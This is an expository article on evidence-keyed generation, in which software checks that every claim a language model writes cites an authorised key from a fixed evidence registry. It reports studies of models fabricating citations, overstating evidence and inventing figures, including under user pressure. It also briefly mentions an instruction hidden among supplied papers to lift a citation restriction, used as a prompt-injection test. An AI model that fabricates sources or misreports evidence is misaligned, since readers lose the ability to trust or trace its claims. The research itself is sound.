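# Evidence-keyed generation: requiring every claim in a language model's output to cite an authorised evidence key

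## Evidence keys and the problem they address

Evidence-keyed generation requires every claim in a large language model's output to cite an identifier from a fixed list. Ordinary software draws up the list without the language model's involvement. Each identifier, called an evidence key, refers to one evidence record, which is a stored fact, measurement or passage with its source and time. The keys and records together form the evidence registry. The model reads the records and writes claims, which are either findings about how things are or recommendations about what someone should do. A program then checks the keys and rejects any claim that cites a key outside the list.

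Published systems of this kind sort money-laundering alerts, forecast blood glucose and explain credit-card choices. Users of any of these systems may later need to trace a sentence back to the data behind it. This is difficult when language models write their own references, because some of those references do not match any real source.

### Why a language model invents references

A language model learns which strings are probable from a large body of text. That text contains enough references for the model to learn their regular form thoroughly (surnames, title, journal, year, identifier). The details of a particular reference are harder to learn, because a paper's subject doesn't determine its third author or the digits of its identifier. If the model hasn't retained those details, it has to produce something that looks right.

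Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a lower bound on such errors. They compare writing with a yes-or-no task: given a string, decide whether it is valid or an error, when half the strings are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if one counts a string as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. Let err be the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv the rate at which it misclassifies strings in the yes-or-no task. Then

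err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid strings, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is small after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from raw text. In the paper's example of birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Because birthdays follow no pattern, the misclassification rate is high for any missing from the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Bibliographic details seem similar, and an earlier theoretical paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), opens with the example of references to non-existent article titles.

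Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but not lower it.

Observed errors fit reasonably well with the idea that models reproduce references they have seen many times and make up the rest. In *GhostCite* (2026), 27.61% of the references that models produced for the publication year 2000 were invented, compared with 98.75% for 2025, and the titles that recurred most often across runs were famous ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites work by Niimi in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count.

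### How often models do it

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, measured the problem in a closed-book setting, where the models had no search tool or documents. They put 144 questions from six subject groups to four models: Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B. Each question came in five versions. One asked for a paragraph with five citations, and the others demanded papers from a recent span of years, asked for a survey-style overview, told the model not to claim access to memorised documents, or combined all three. The 2,880 runs yielded 17,443 citations.

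A program looked up every citation in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match from 0 to 1, weighting the title at 60%. Citations that scored 0.85 or more were counted as existing works, those below 0.60 as fabrications, and those in between as unresolved. The table shows the share of citations counted as existing.

| Model | Plain request | Recent years only | Survey style | Non-disclosure | All three |
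|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.475 | 0.349 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4o | 0.235 | 0.019 | 0.203 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.090 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.001 |

No model exceeded 0.475. The citations still all had well-formed bibliographic fields, and when the prompt restricted publication years, at most 2.7% of any model's citations broke the restriction. A program that checked only format and dates would have passed nearly all of the citations.

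The rates are somewhat too low, because the unresolved group (36% to 61% of citations, depending on model and prompt) contains a few real papers. The researchers checked 100 citations by hand, including 35 unresolved ones. Of those 35, 4 existed, 16 were fabricated, and 15 could not be settled either way. Redistributing the unresolved citations in those proportions raises the best rate only to 0.52.

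None of those four models is current. Newer models fabricate references less often, but they still do it. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to fill in a missing reference in biomedical passages, again without web search. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were fabrications; for the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabrications. The test is harsh, since 50 of its 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference when first published.

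Topaz and colleagues also found errors in references to real papers. When the title and an identifier both led to the same real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the first author was correct and the model had made up the others.

### Three ways a citation can fail

The example used here and in later sections is entirely invented. An organisation carries out an access review, a periodic check of who can log in to its systems and with what rights. Software has collected four evidence records, and a language model will write up the findings and recommendations.

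| Evidence key | Evidence record |
|---|---|
| MFA-01 | 14 of 220 active accounts have no second login factor |
| ADM-02 | 3 of 9 administrator accounts have been unused for 90 days |
| LOG-03 | The system keeps logs for 30 days |
| POL-04 | Policy requires 90 days of logs and a second factor on every account |

A sound finding would be that 14 active accounts lack the second factor that policy requires, citing MFA-01 and POL-04. A sound recommendation would be to extend log retention to 90 days, citing LOG-03 and POL-04.

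Now suppose the model writes that staff often reuse passwords and cites PWD-05, but no record has that key. Zhao and colleagues counted this kind of failure, in which the cited source does not exist.

Or suppose the personnel system holds a record of which administrators are on long-term leave. That record might well explain the unused accounts, but nobody supplied it for this review, and the review's readers may have no right to see it. A claim that cites it would cite a real source that the model had no permission to use. A lookup in a general database would not catch this, because it would find the record.

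In the third failure, the key is valid but the record it identifies does not support the claim. For example, a model might write "Former employees still control three administrator accounts" and cite ADM-02, a real record that it was allowed to cite. That record gives a count of unused accounts but has no information about who holds them.

These failures call for different tests. If the registry lists every record that this output may cite, a program can identify exactly which citations are to non-existent or forbidden sources by comparing each cited key with the list. Whether ADM-02 supports a sentence about former employees depends on what the sentence means, so comparing keys cannot settle it. Both Zhao and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues checked whether a paper existed, but not whether it supported the text.

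### The pipeline in outline

In the access review, a script would query the login system, count the active accounts without a second factor, and store the result under the key MFA-01 with its source and the time of the query. Other scripts would produce the remaining records. Code would then select the authorised keys, which are the ones this output may cite given the user and the run. The language model would receive the records and return a list of claims, each with its text and the keys it relies on. Some systems also use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given format at each step of generation.

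When the model has finished, a program runs a membership check, which tests whether every cited key is in the authorised set. If a claim fails, the program can drop it or return it to the model with the error message, which is known as a repair pass. People or a second model then separately evaluate semantic faithfulness, which means checking whether any claim goes beyond or contradicts the evidence it cites.

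Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built all of these stages into a system for anti-money-laundering alerts, which a bank must dismiss, monitor or escalate. Each evidence item has a stable identifier, a source type, a timestamp and an access label, and the software removes forbidden items before passing the rest to the model. The model may cite only the identifiers it receives. If an output cites any other identifier, a verifier sends it back with a message describing the error.

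On synthetic test data, a model working without retrieved evidence gave valid identifiers in 62% of its citations. The figure was 96% with retrieved evidence and 98% in the full system, which also tests whether decisions change when the evidence does. A system that withheld every output with an unknown identifier would score 100% by construction, so the remaining 2% presumably comes from outputs that still failed after repair. The share of sentences supported by their cited evidence was lower in all three cases, at 54%, 83% and 88%, even though the test was lenient and only required the cited item to contain the names and figures in the sentence.

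*GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checking keys is still useful with a strong current model. Claude Opus 5 forecast blood glucose by writing and running small programs. After each successful program, the surrounding software issued an evidence reference, and the final forecast had to cite at least one. Over 576 forecasts, the software rejected 39 submissions, 38 of them for citing a reference it had never issued, which a reader could not have traced to any evidence. The rejections came from 24 forecasts, about 4% of the total, and in all 24 the model later submitted a valid answer. Some of the errors may be copying slips, since the references contain a long string of hexadecimal digits, and a short key such as MFA-01 might produce fewer.

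### How this differs from retrieval with requested citations

The more familiar remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds documents, software places them in the prompt, and the prompt asks the model to cite them. This gives the model real sources but doesn't force it to cite them, and it can still get a title or web address wrong when it types them out itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a scholarly database may still corrupt the bibliographic data while processing the search results.

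Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured this in ten commercial systems with web search, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses each system cited were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. A research agent that cited 113 addresses per question had the highest rate. For four OpenAI models, every dead address had no archived copy, which is hard to explain if the addresses came straight from search results.

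With evidence keys, the model cites a source by writing only its key, and software fills in the source, date and authors from the record. The model therefore cannot add invented co-authors to a citation, like those Topaz and colleagues found. The set of citable sources is also fixed before generation starts, and a claim that cites anything outside it does not reach the reader unchanged. The two approaches overlap, however. A retrieval system that numbers its passages and rejects any number it did not assign is already using evidence keys, even if its designers call them something else.

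### Earlier work and other names

Checking generated text against a list of permitted contents is older than large language models. Data-to-text systems turn structured data into sentences, and their builders described the input as slots, such as a restaurant's name or price range. In *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) trained a network to write sentences with slot tokens in place of values, which software then filled in. They ranked candidate sentences partly by slot error rate, (p + q)/N, where p is the number of missing slots, q the number of redundant ones and N the number the sentence should contain. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a later competition in the same field that also counted wrong values and repetitions, and labelled content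 absent from the input as hallucination. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to free text in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their model, GopherCite, answered questions with a quotation from a web page, and software restricted its quotations to exact strings from that page. Human raters judged the answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of questions and 67% on a harder one. Menick and colleagues also warn that a well-supported claim can still be false, because the page itself may be wrong.

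Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, returned to structured data with a method called SymGen. The model writes the name of a data field where a value belongs, and a parser inserts the value. On basketball statistics, over 99% of these references pointed to the right field, compared with 35% to 46% for a program that matched values to fields after the text was written, and people verified the resulting texts 20% faster. By early 2025 the wider field had grown large enough for Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, to survey 134 papers, 96 of them from 2024. In 96% of the studies the evidence was text, mostly whole documents or paragraphs, and registries of single measurements, like the one in the access review, were rare.

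Schreieder and colleagues complain of inconsistent terminology, and newer systems have added to it. Torres and colleagues use the terms "output contract" and "provenance constraints". Gupta's *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes "grounded narrations", in which an optimiser chooses a set of credit cards and a language model explains the choice using the optimiser's evidence identifiers. *ProCARE* (2026), a system for automating studies of health data, has "evidence contracts" and includes a factual sentence in its report only if the sentence has an "evidence certificate". In *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026), the citable unit is an "evidence record" that lists the claims it supports and those it does not. Because the names vary, a literature search will find more by looking for the shared mechanism, which is a fixed set of identifiers and a program that rejects all others, than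 by using any one term.

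## How the evidence registry is built and its keys authorised

Software builds the evidence registry and selects the authorised keys before the language model writes anything. It also locks the records so that they don't change during the run.

### Producing the records

The simplest records are results that code computes from structured data, such as the count behind MFA-01 in the access review. *Noësis* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for small models, uses such records for questions about peaks. While loading the data, the system finds each series' highest and lowest values and where they occur, and stores them as facts. When a question concerns that series, the system copies the facts unchanged to the top of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to do any arithmetic.

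The choice of which results the code stores also matters. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, generated reports on brain scans of obese and normal-weight adults. Using their main statistical model, they found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between the groups, but only 8 remained once a second model adjusted for body mass index. Their software puts both results into a single claim. If the registry had held only the larger figure, a report could have cited a genuine record for an effect that almost disappears after adjustment.

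Documents are harder, because code can't easily extract facts from prose. Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026), in *Ingest-Time Fact Compilation for Cost-Efficient and Reliable Question Answering over Revised Corpora*, use a cheap language model to rewrite passages as self-contained facts. An automatic judge found that the source supported 97.6% of the facts from Federal Reserve press conferences and all of those from Wikipedia. At the lower rate, about one stored fact in forty is unsupported but still appears with a source. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026), a study of openly released language models, treats fields extracted by a model only as candidate evidence until rules have validated them, and prefers an ordinary parser wherever structured data exist.

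### Identifiers, sources and missing values

Software can identify records by numbering them with a counter or by hashing their content. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, hashes a tool's name, its sorted arguments and its output, so it can detect a repeated result instead of storing it twice.

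*Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* combines both approaches. Its system, TrialDiff, records amendments to entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials. Each identifier contains the trial's number, the versions before and after the amendment, and part of a hash of the record. A reader can see which amendment an identifier refers to, and a record with different content gets a different identifier.

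The record also needs enough detail for someone to find the original. In *PRISMA* (2026), a design for managing pharmaceutical knowledge, every provenance entry names a document, its version, its hash and at least one specific part of the document. If the hash does not match that version, the entry is invalid. The record should also store both the time a query ran and the period its result describes, since the two may differ.

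Missing values need their own representation. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, require software to store an unavailable measurement as empty, never as zero, with a reason that a program can read. TrialDiff initially handled missing data incorrectly in a rule that looked for stopped trials whose registration no longer explained why they had stopped. Where TrialDiff had not stored the later version of an entry, the code treated the missing file as a missing explanation, so nine of the thirteen records in that category reported a change that had never happened.

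### Canonical form, hashing and freezing

Two files with the same data will have different hashes if their bytes differ, for example if one lists a count before a total and the other lists the total first. Software avoids this by writing every record in a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields, fixed formatting and sorted lists. It hashes that form and stores the hash outside the record, because a record can't contain the hash of its own complete text.

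The rules that interpret the data can also change, so TrialDiff stores a hash of its rules as well as a version number for the data. It computes the hash from both the program code and the written definitions. Including the code proved useful when the developer found a second error. The code that looked for outcomes deleted from a trial's registration mishandled repeated deletions from a list and ignored the deletion of a whole list, so it missed three cases. The written definition was already correct, so a hash of the definition alone would have stayed the same while the records changed.

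Once the records are complete, the software freezes them for the run, and later measurements go into the next version of the registry. Otherwise, a record could change after the model read it but before the checker looked it up, and the checker would test the claim against evidence that was not in the model's input.

### What determinism provides

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. If one builds the registry, anyone with the source data and the code can rebuild it and compare hashes. Two independent rebuilds of TrialDiff's records produced identical bytes. A membership check on a saved output will also give the same result if it is rerun next year.

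By default, a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment in which He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove random choice. Changing the inference software made all 1,000 outputs identical, but most users can't make that change. It is therefore more practical to verify a stored record than to regenerate an answer and check whether it matches.

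Reports can vary between runs even when the registry is fixed. Fan and colleagues compared the numbers in reports from repeated runs on the same frozen evidence. The overlap in brain-scan reports was 61.1% when the model chose which values to put into a template. When code chose the claims and the model wrote only the linking prose, the overlap rose by 37.4 percentage points in brain-scan reports and 20.5 points in clinical-trial reports.

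Determinism also doesn't make a record true. If a scanner overlooks a group of accounts, MFA-01 will contain the same wrong count in every run, and its hash will match every time. Rerunning TrialDiff's code would likewise have reproduced its false records about stopped trials. Those errors were detectable because each record included the registry's own description of the amendment, which in those nine cases showed no change to the explanation. An independently written filter found the missed deletions by scanning all 4,485 amendments in the collection.

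### Storing evidence by copy or by reference

TrialDiff's published package contains 97 records with 109 class memberships. A class membership is a statement that an amendment meets a defined condition, for example that the trial's main outcome measure changed after data collection for it had ended. Any reader can use the package to confirm that each record is unaltered, but it contains enough information to check only 80 of the 109 memberships. All 80 belong to one class, whose test uses only the amendment. The tests for the other four classes depend on the earlier version of the entry, which the records identify by its hash but do not include. A reader who obtains that version elsewhere can use the hash to confirm that it is the right one.

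Including everything would close this gap, but it would also copy sensitive data into more places. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for security teams in finance that stores references to sensitive evidence, rather than copies, wherever feasible. A finding about a suspicious email would cite a key such as evt:siem/alert/EML-7726, and the alert would stay in the monitoring system. The finding could then pass through dashboards, reports and logs without spreading customer data. The proposal has not yet been tested.

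A reference fails if its target changes. Ozturk and Aydiner give the example of a system that cites the right passage in a document that someone has since overwritten. A stored hash would reveal the change but could not restore the passage. A sensible compromise is to copy the few values a claim needs and refer to the rest. The access review could copy the count of 14 accounts and leave their owners' names in the login system, although a reader without access to that system would have to take the count on trust.

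### The binding between key and record

Whichever method it uses, the registry must preserve the binding, the stored link from a key to its record. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that link is missing, using saved logs of AI agents that carried out tasks in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to list the inputs it relied on, using local identifiers such as in-3, and the full log contained a table that matched these identifiers to records. The 96 candidate runs yielded 64 usable cases, each with one action and one value to trace, such as the account number that received a payment.

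Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the evidence much as a forensic investigator would. They had to identify the earlier records that contained the value, and then the ones among them that the agent had cited. If H is the set of earlier records containing the value, B the agent's list of identifiers and m the table, the cited records are

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

In 36 cases a reader could answer without the table, for example because the agent had listed no inputs. In the other 28 the table was essential, and a reader without it should have replied that the evidence was insufficient. In one of these, an agent had paid a bill and cited in-3. The bill was the only earlier record with the recipient's account number, so a reader would naturally guess, correctly, that in-3 meant the bill, but the evidence didn't establish this.

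The researchers ran each case with and without the table. They also replaced the identifiers with opaque ones ("ref_" followed by 16 hexadecimal characters), in case names like in-3 were prompting the guesses. The next table covers the 28 cases that needed the binding. The numbers in brackets are counts of unsupported answers that nevertheless matched the full log.

| Evidence supplied | Luna: supported | Luna: unsupported | Sonnet: supported | Sonnet: unsupported |
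|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original keys, no table | 0 | 21 (12) | 0 | 26 (22) |
| Original keys and table | 21 | 5 (0) | 24 | 4 (0) |
| Renamed keys, no table | 0 | 14 (11) | 0 | 26 (20) |
| Renamed keys and table | 19 | 5 (0) | 25 | 3 (0) |

Without the table, Sonnet made unsupported assertions in 26 of the 28 cases, even though it had found every record containing the value in all 64. Of those 26 assertions, 22 were right, so a test that scored only correctness would have passed them. With the original keys, the table raised the number of answers that the evidence justified from 26 to 49 out of 64 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. Agreement with the full log rose less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna, so much of the benefit came from making correct guesses checkable.

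Renaming the keys reduced Luna's unsupported assertions from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Averaged over tasks, it had no clear effect on either model's accuracy. Each model answered only once per condition, so some of the difference may be chance.

Even with the complete table, the models gave 12 to 16 unjustified answers out of 64. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the identifiers gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. This is a good reason to leave the lookup to code. The study can't show how often real systems lose their bindings, because Yun and colleagues removed them on purpose. Its cases also come from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank.

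### The authorised set

A registry may serve many users and many kinds of report. For each output, code selects a smaller set of keys. If K is the set of keys in the frozen registry, u the user and r the run, with its task and start time, one can write

A(u, r) = {k ∈ K : u may read k, k belongs to the task of r, and k is valid at the time of r}

The set of authorised keys may differ by user and by task. It can also vary between findings in the same report. *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* (2026) describes software that explains patterns in how people use a product. For each finding, the software selects only facts that concern the same entities as the finding, hold during its time window and have a confidence above a set minimum.

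Fatouros and colleagues collect the permissions in one typed object, which names the organisation, the user, the user's role, the permitted data and an expiry time. No component can retrieve a document or produce a finding without this object. A component may pass on a narrower version but never a broader one. Text in the prompt can describe the organisation's rules but can't grant access.

Search engines don't supply this protection, because they rank documents by relevance. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, add an explicit permission test P. For a query q, the system may return document d to user u only if

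relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where θ is the relevance threshold. They built a collection of 300 documents belonging equally to three fictional tenants (departments or customers that share a system) and sent 300 queries in which a user of one tenant sought another's data. Without the permission test, 98% to 100% of the queries returned forbidden text. With it, none did, and the search took about 19 milliseconds longer.

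The permission test has to run before the software builds the prompt. If it only checked the cited keys afterwards, the model could repeat the content of a forbidden record without citing it. Ideally the test also runs inside the search. When Arceo and Narsing filtered results after the search, nothing leaked, but other tenants' documents crowded out the permitted ones. The share of the relevant documents that appeared in the top five results fell from 1.000 with 100 text chunks in the database to 0.002 with 50,000, which would have left the model almost nothing useful to cite.

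All of this depends on correct ownership labels. Arceo and Narsing attach them when a document enters the system. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, reports one test in which access rules inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. It also reports that some defences based on graph search remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

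### Expired and withdrawn records

A record that is accurate about last year may not support a finding about today. Wild and colleagues use code to decide which record applies. Their rules exclude drafts, rejected entries and entries with a future date, then select the highest remaining revision. A revocation removes the document it names. If the selected entry is a deletion notice that has taken effect, the answer is "unknown" rather than an older value.

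They also tested whether a model could apply these rules itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model, received 64 unfiltered rows per question and gave the right value, source and revision in 1 of 30 trials. When code had already applied the rules, the model succeeded in all 30, but the comparison is uneven because it then saw only the row the rules had selected. GLM 5.2, a stronger model, averaged 73% on a smaller sample of the unfiltered questions, so the difficulty depends partly on the model's capability. Still, there is little reason to have a model apply the rules once the rows have typed fields for revision, state and date.

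A key removed from the authorised set can stay in the registry, because older reports may still cite it and their readers need to see what it meant. TrialDiff still returns the original bytes for a superseded identifier, with a pointer to the newer version. Its error notices distinguish corrections that withdraw class memberships, which may invalidate existing citations, from corrections that only add them. If a source must be deleted entirely, perhaps for legal reasons, the registry can keep a marker in its place. *Deterministic, Model-Independent Grounding-Integrity Mechanisms for Retrieval-Augmented and Agentic Language-Model Systems* (Wenzel, 2026) describes a registry shared by several tools, and a later revision by Wenzel adds such markers, called citation tombstones, and visible notices about deleted sources.

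### Evidence derived from model output

A registry needs to separate primary evidence, such as a measurement or an original document, from derived evidence, which includes anything a model has concluded, summarised or recalled. Otherwise, a model's guess could become evidence without anyone checking it. For example, if a model wrote in last quarter's access review that administrators manage their accounts well, and the software saved that sentence as a record, this quarter's model could cite it with a valid key. Wenzel's registry marks the distinction and classes recalled conversation as derived. Records in *FindLink* (2026), a system that assesses connections between scientific papers, have an origin field that separates source observations from authors' claims and from candidates derived later.

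The model should not assign these labels itself. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether AI agents that operate computers have completed their tasks. The software that runs the checking tools labels each piece of evidence as attested if it shows the state of the computer, or asserted if it records only what the agent intended or reported. An agent's message that it has saved a file can prompt a further check, but isn't enough on its own to establish that the file was saved. In a test on Android tasks, the system wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed attempts, compared with 15.4% for a model that judged the recorded observations in a single pass. The two methods differ in several other ways, so the labels may account for only part of the improvement.

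Derived records can still be useful if they keep the keys of the records behind them. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal assistants, gives the example of a family relationship that no single document establishes but a registration slip, a bank transfer and a chat message together do. The answer must cite all three, but the searches that led from one to the next do not count as evidence. The rewritten facts of Wild and colleagues are also derived, so a registry that uses them should keep the original passages. A model's earlier output is primary evidence only for claims about what the model wrote.

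### Choosing keys and their granularity

Long random identifiers are difficult for models to reproduce. In a short engineering note, *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors*, Bhayani (2026) argues that models asked for one tend to produce a string that looks right but doesn't exist, and recommends plain integers instead. The invented references in *GlucoAgent* fit this account. But errors in short keys are harder to detect. A miscopied long random key almost certainly matches nothing, so the membership check catches it, whereas a model that writes 13 instead of 12 has probably cited another real record. Readable keys such as MFA-01 reduce that risk because the letters indicate the subject, but they make it easier to guess a plausible key and can reveal something about records the user isn't allowed to see.

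The amount of evidence behind each key also matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided documents into citable chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and gave 585 questions to four open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. A judge model scored precision (the share of cited chunks that were relevant) and recall (how fully the cited chunks together supported the statement). The researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text.

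In all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, the smallest available chunks gave worse citations than some larger size, and in 12 of them the best size was four or eight sentences. When Llama 3.3-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, its combined score was 0.372 with single-sentence chunks and 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks. The correctness of the answers hardly changed. Precision favours large chunks, because one relevant sentence is enough for the whole chunk to count. Recall does not have this bias, and it fell at the largest available size in 14 of the 16 combinations.

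Small chunks are supposed to help human readers, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how long checking takes. When each sentence had its own key, their models cited about nine separate sentences per statement in the 8-to-15-sentence range, and only 30% to 39% of those sentences were relevant. Choosing a chunk size is easier for computed evidence, because one measurement with its denominator and date is a natural unit.

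A key that covers a whole document is easy to create but causes problems in use. Any claim that cites it passes the membership check, even if little of the document is relevant to the claim, and the reader has to search for the relevant passage. If one paragraph is confidential, the software must either withhold the entire document or expose that paragraph. Every edit changes the document's hash, so a correction on page 40 makes a citation to page 2 look out of date.

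## Restricting the model to valid keys during generation

Once code has selected the authorised keys, the model must then cite only those keys. A developer can ask for this in the prompt, describe it in an output schema, or enforce it token by token with constrained decoding. Only constrained decoding makes an invalid key impossible to write, but it can hide that the model had no suitable evidence.

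### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest method is to put the records and their keys in the prompt and tell the model to cite nothing else. This works with any model, but the model can still cite something else.

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. They gave the models four real papers and asked for a related-work section with a citation for each of six subtopics, the last two of which the papers didn't cover. Ordinary instructions let the models cite any literature they knew, while Paper Pilot's rules limited them to the four papers and required a placeholder for unsupported subtopics. The researchers collected 90 drafts across three sets of papers and used a program to look up each cited identifier in a public database.

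| Model and instructions | Fabricated citations | Unsupported subtopics marked with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o mini, Paper Pilot | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2, Paper Pilot | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4o mini covered all 60 unsupported subtopics in confident prose with no citations. GPT-5.2 tried to provide the required citations, but 25.2% of those it gave were fabricated. Of the 34 fabricated citations, 7 had identifiers that don't exist and 27 attached the wrong authors or year to a real identifier. The stronger model fabricated more citations, apparently because it followed the citation requirement more closely.

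Paper Pilot's rules eliminated fabricated citations in this test and turned 88 of the 90 gaps into placeholders. But the rules both restricted the sources and gave the model a way to report a gap, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

The rules were also less reliable when the user insisted on citations. In a follow-up test, the user replied that the editor wanted real citations and would not accept placeholders. GPT-4o mini then supplied an invented or unauthorised citation for 72% of the unsupported subtopics, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Neither model was affected by an instruction hidden among the supplied papers to treat the restriction as no longer in force.

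Two preliminary tests used small synthetic datasets. In one, the researchers asked for results that the data did not contain, such as a p-value. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4o mini invented a number for every missing result and GPT-5.2 did so for 73% of them. Paper Pilot's rules reduced these rates to 27% for GPT-4o mini and zero for GPT-5.2. In the other test, the researchers asked the models to make an approved paragraph more compelling. All 45 revisions under ordinary instructions overstated the evidence, and so did 28 of 45 under the rules, mostly by removing cautious wording. Restricting the model to valid keys would not prevent this, because it can remove cautious wording and keep the same citations.

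### A schema with a closed list of keys

An output schema is a machine-readable description of the permitted output. Developers usually write it in JSON Schema, a language for describing structured data, where an "enum" is a closed list of values that a field may take. In the invented access review, the schema for one claim could define these two fields:

```json
{
  "text": {"type": "string"},
  "evidence": {
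    "type": "array",
    "items": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["MFA-01", "ADM-02", "LOG-03", "POL-04"]
    },
    "minItems": 1
  }
}
```

The last setting requires at least one key. For each run, code fills in the list from the authorised set, so the schema never contains a key that this user may not cite. The list restricts only the evidence field, and the model could still write "according to PWD-05" in the text field, so software should build the visible citations from the evidence field alone.

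A schema takes effect only if software enforces it, either by checking the finished output and rejecting what doesn't match or by constraining the model during generation. Some modes enforce less than others, which matters when choosing a service. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the older "JSON mode" ensures only that the output is valid JSON, whereas Structured Outputs also makes it match the schema and rules out invalid enum values.

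OpenAI allows at most 1,000 enum values across a whole schema. If one list has more than 250 values, they can total at most 15,000 characters, so 1,000 keys in one list could average only 15 characters each. With a larger registry, each request can authorise only some of the keys. The first request with a new schema also takes longer while the service processes it, so a system that builds a different list for every run will face this delay repeatedly.

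Not every service can enforce the minimum of one key. OpenAI supports it for its standard models but not for fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further. Databricks does not enforce length or size limits on arrays, according to its *Structured outputs* documentation. In these cases, an empty evidence list can satisfy the enforced part of the schema, so a program has to count the keys afterwards.

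### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. Constrained decoding adds a program that tracks the output so far and blocks any token that would make a valid output impossible.

For a simple list of claims, this program can be a finite-state automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads tokens. More deeply nested formats need a grammar (a set of rules for building valid strings) and an incremental parser. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a parser that takes the grammar and the partial output and returns the tokens allowed next.

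In the access review, suppose that "MFA", "ADM", "LOG" and "POL" are single tokens, as are the numbered endings. The main states would be:

| State | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|
| Inside the claim's text | Any text, or the quotation mark that ends it |
| Start of a key | MFA, ADM, LOG or POL |
| After MFA | -01 |
| After a complete key | The end of the list, or a comma followed by another key |

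The automaton prevents the model from closing the list until it has written a complete key, so it enforces the minimum of one key as well as the spelling. Tokens don't always line up with the grammar's symbols, since one token may contain a quotation mark and the first letters of a key. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles this by analysing the vocabulary and the grammar's symbols together beforehand, which keeps the check fast during generation.

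Let p(t | x) be the model's probability for token t after the partial output x. Let v(x, t) be 1 if at least one valid output begins with x followed by t, and 0 otherwise. The sampler then uses the probabilities

q(t | x) = p(t | x) · v(x, t) / Σₛ p(s | x) · v(x, s)

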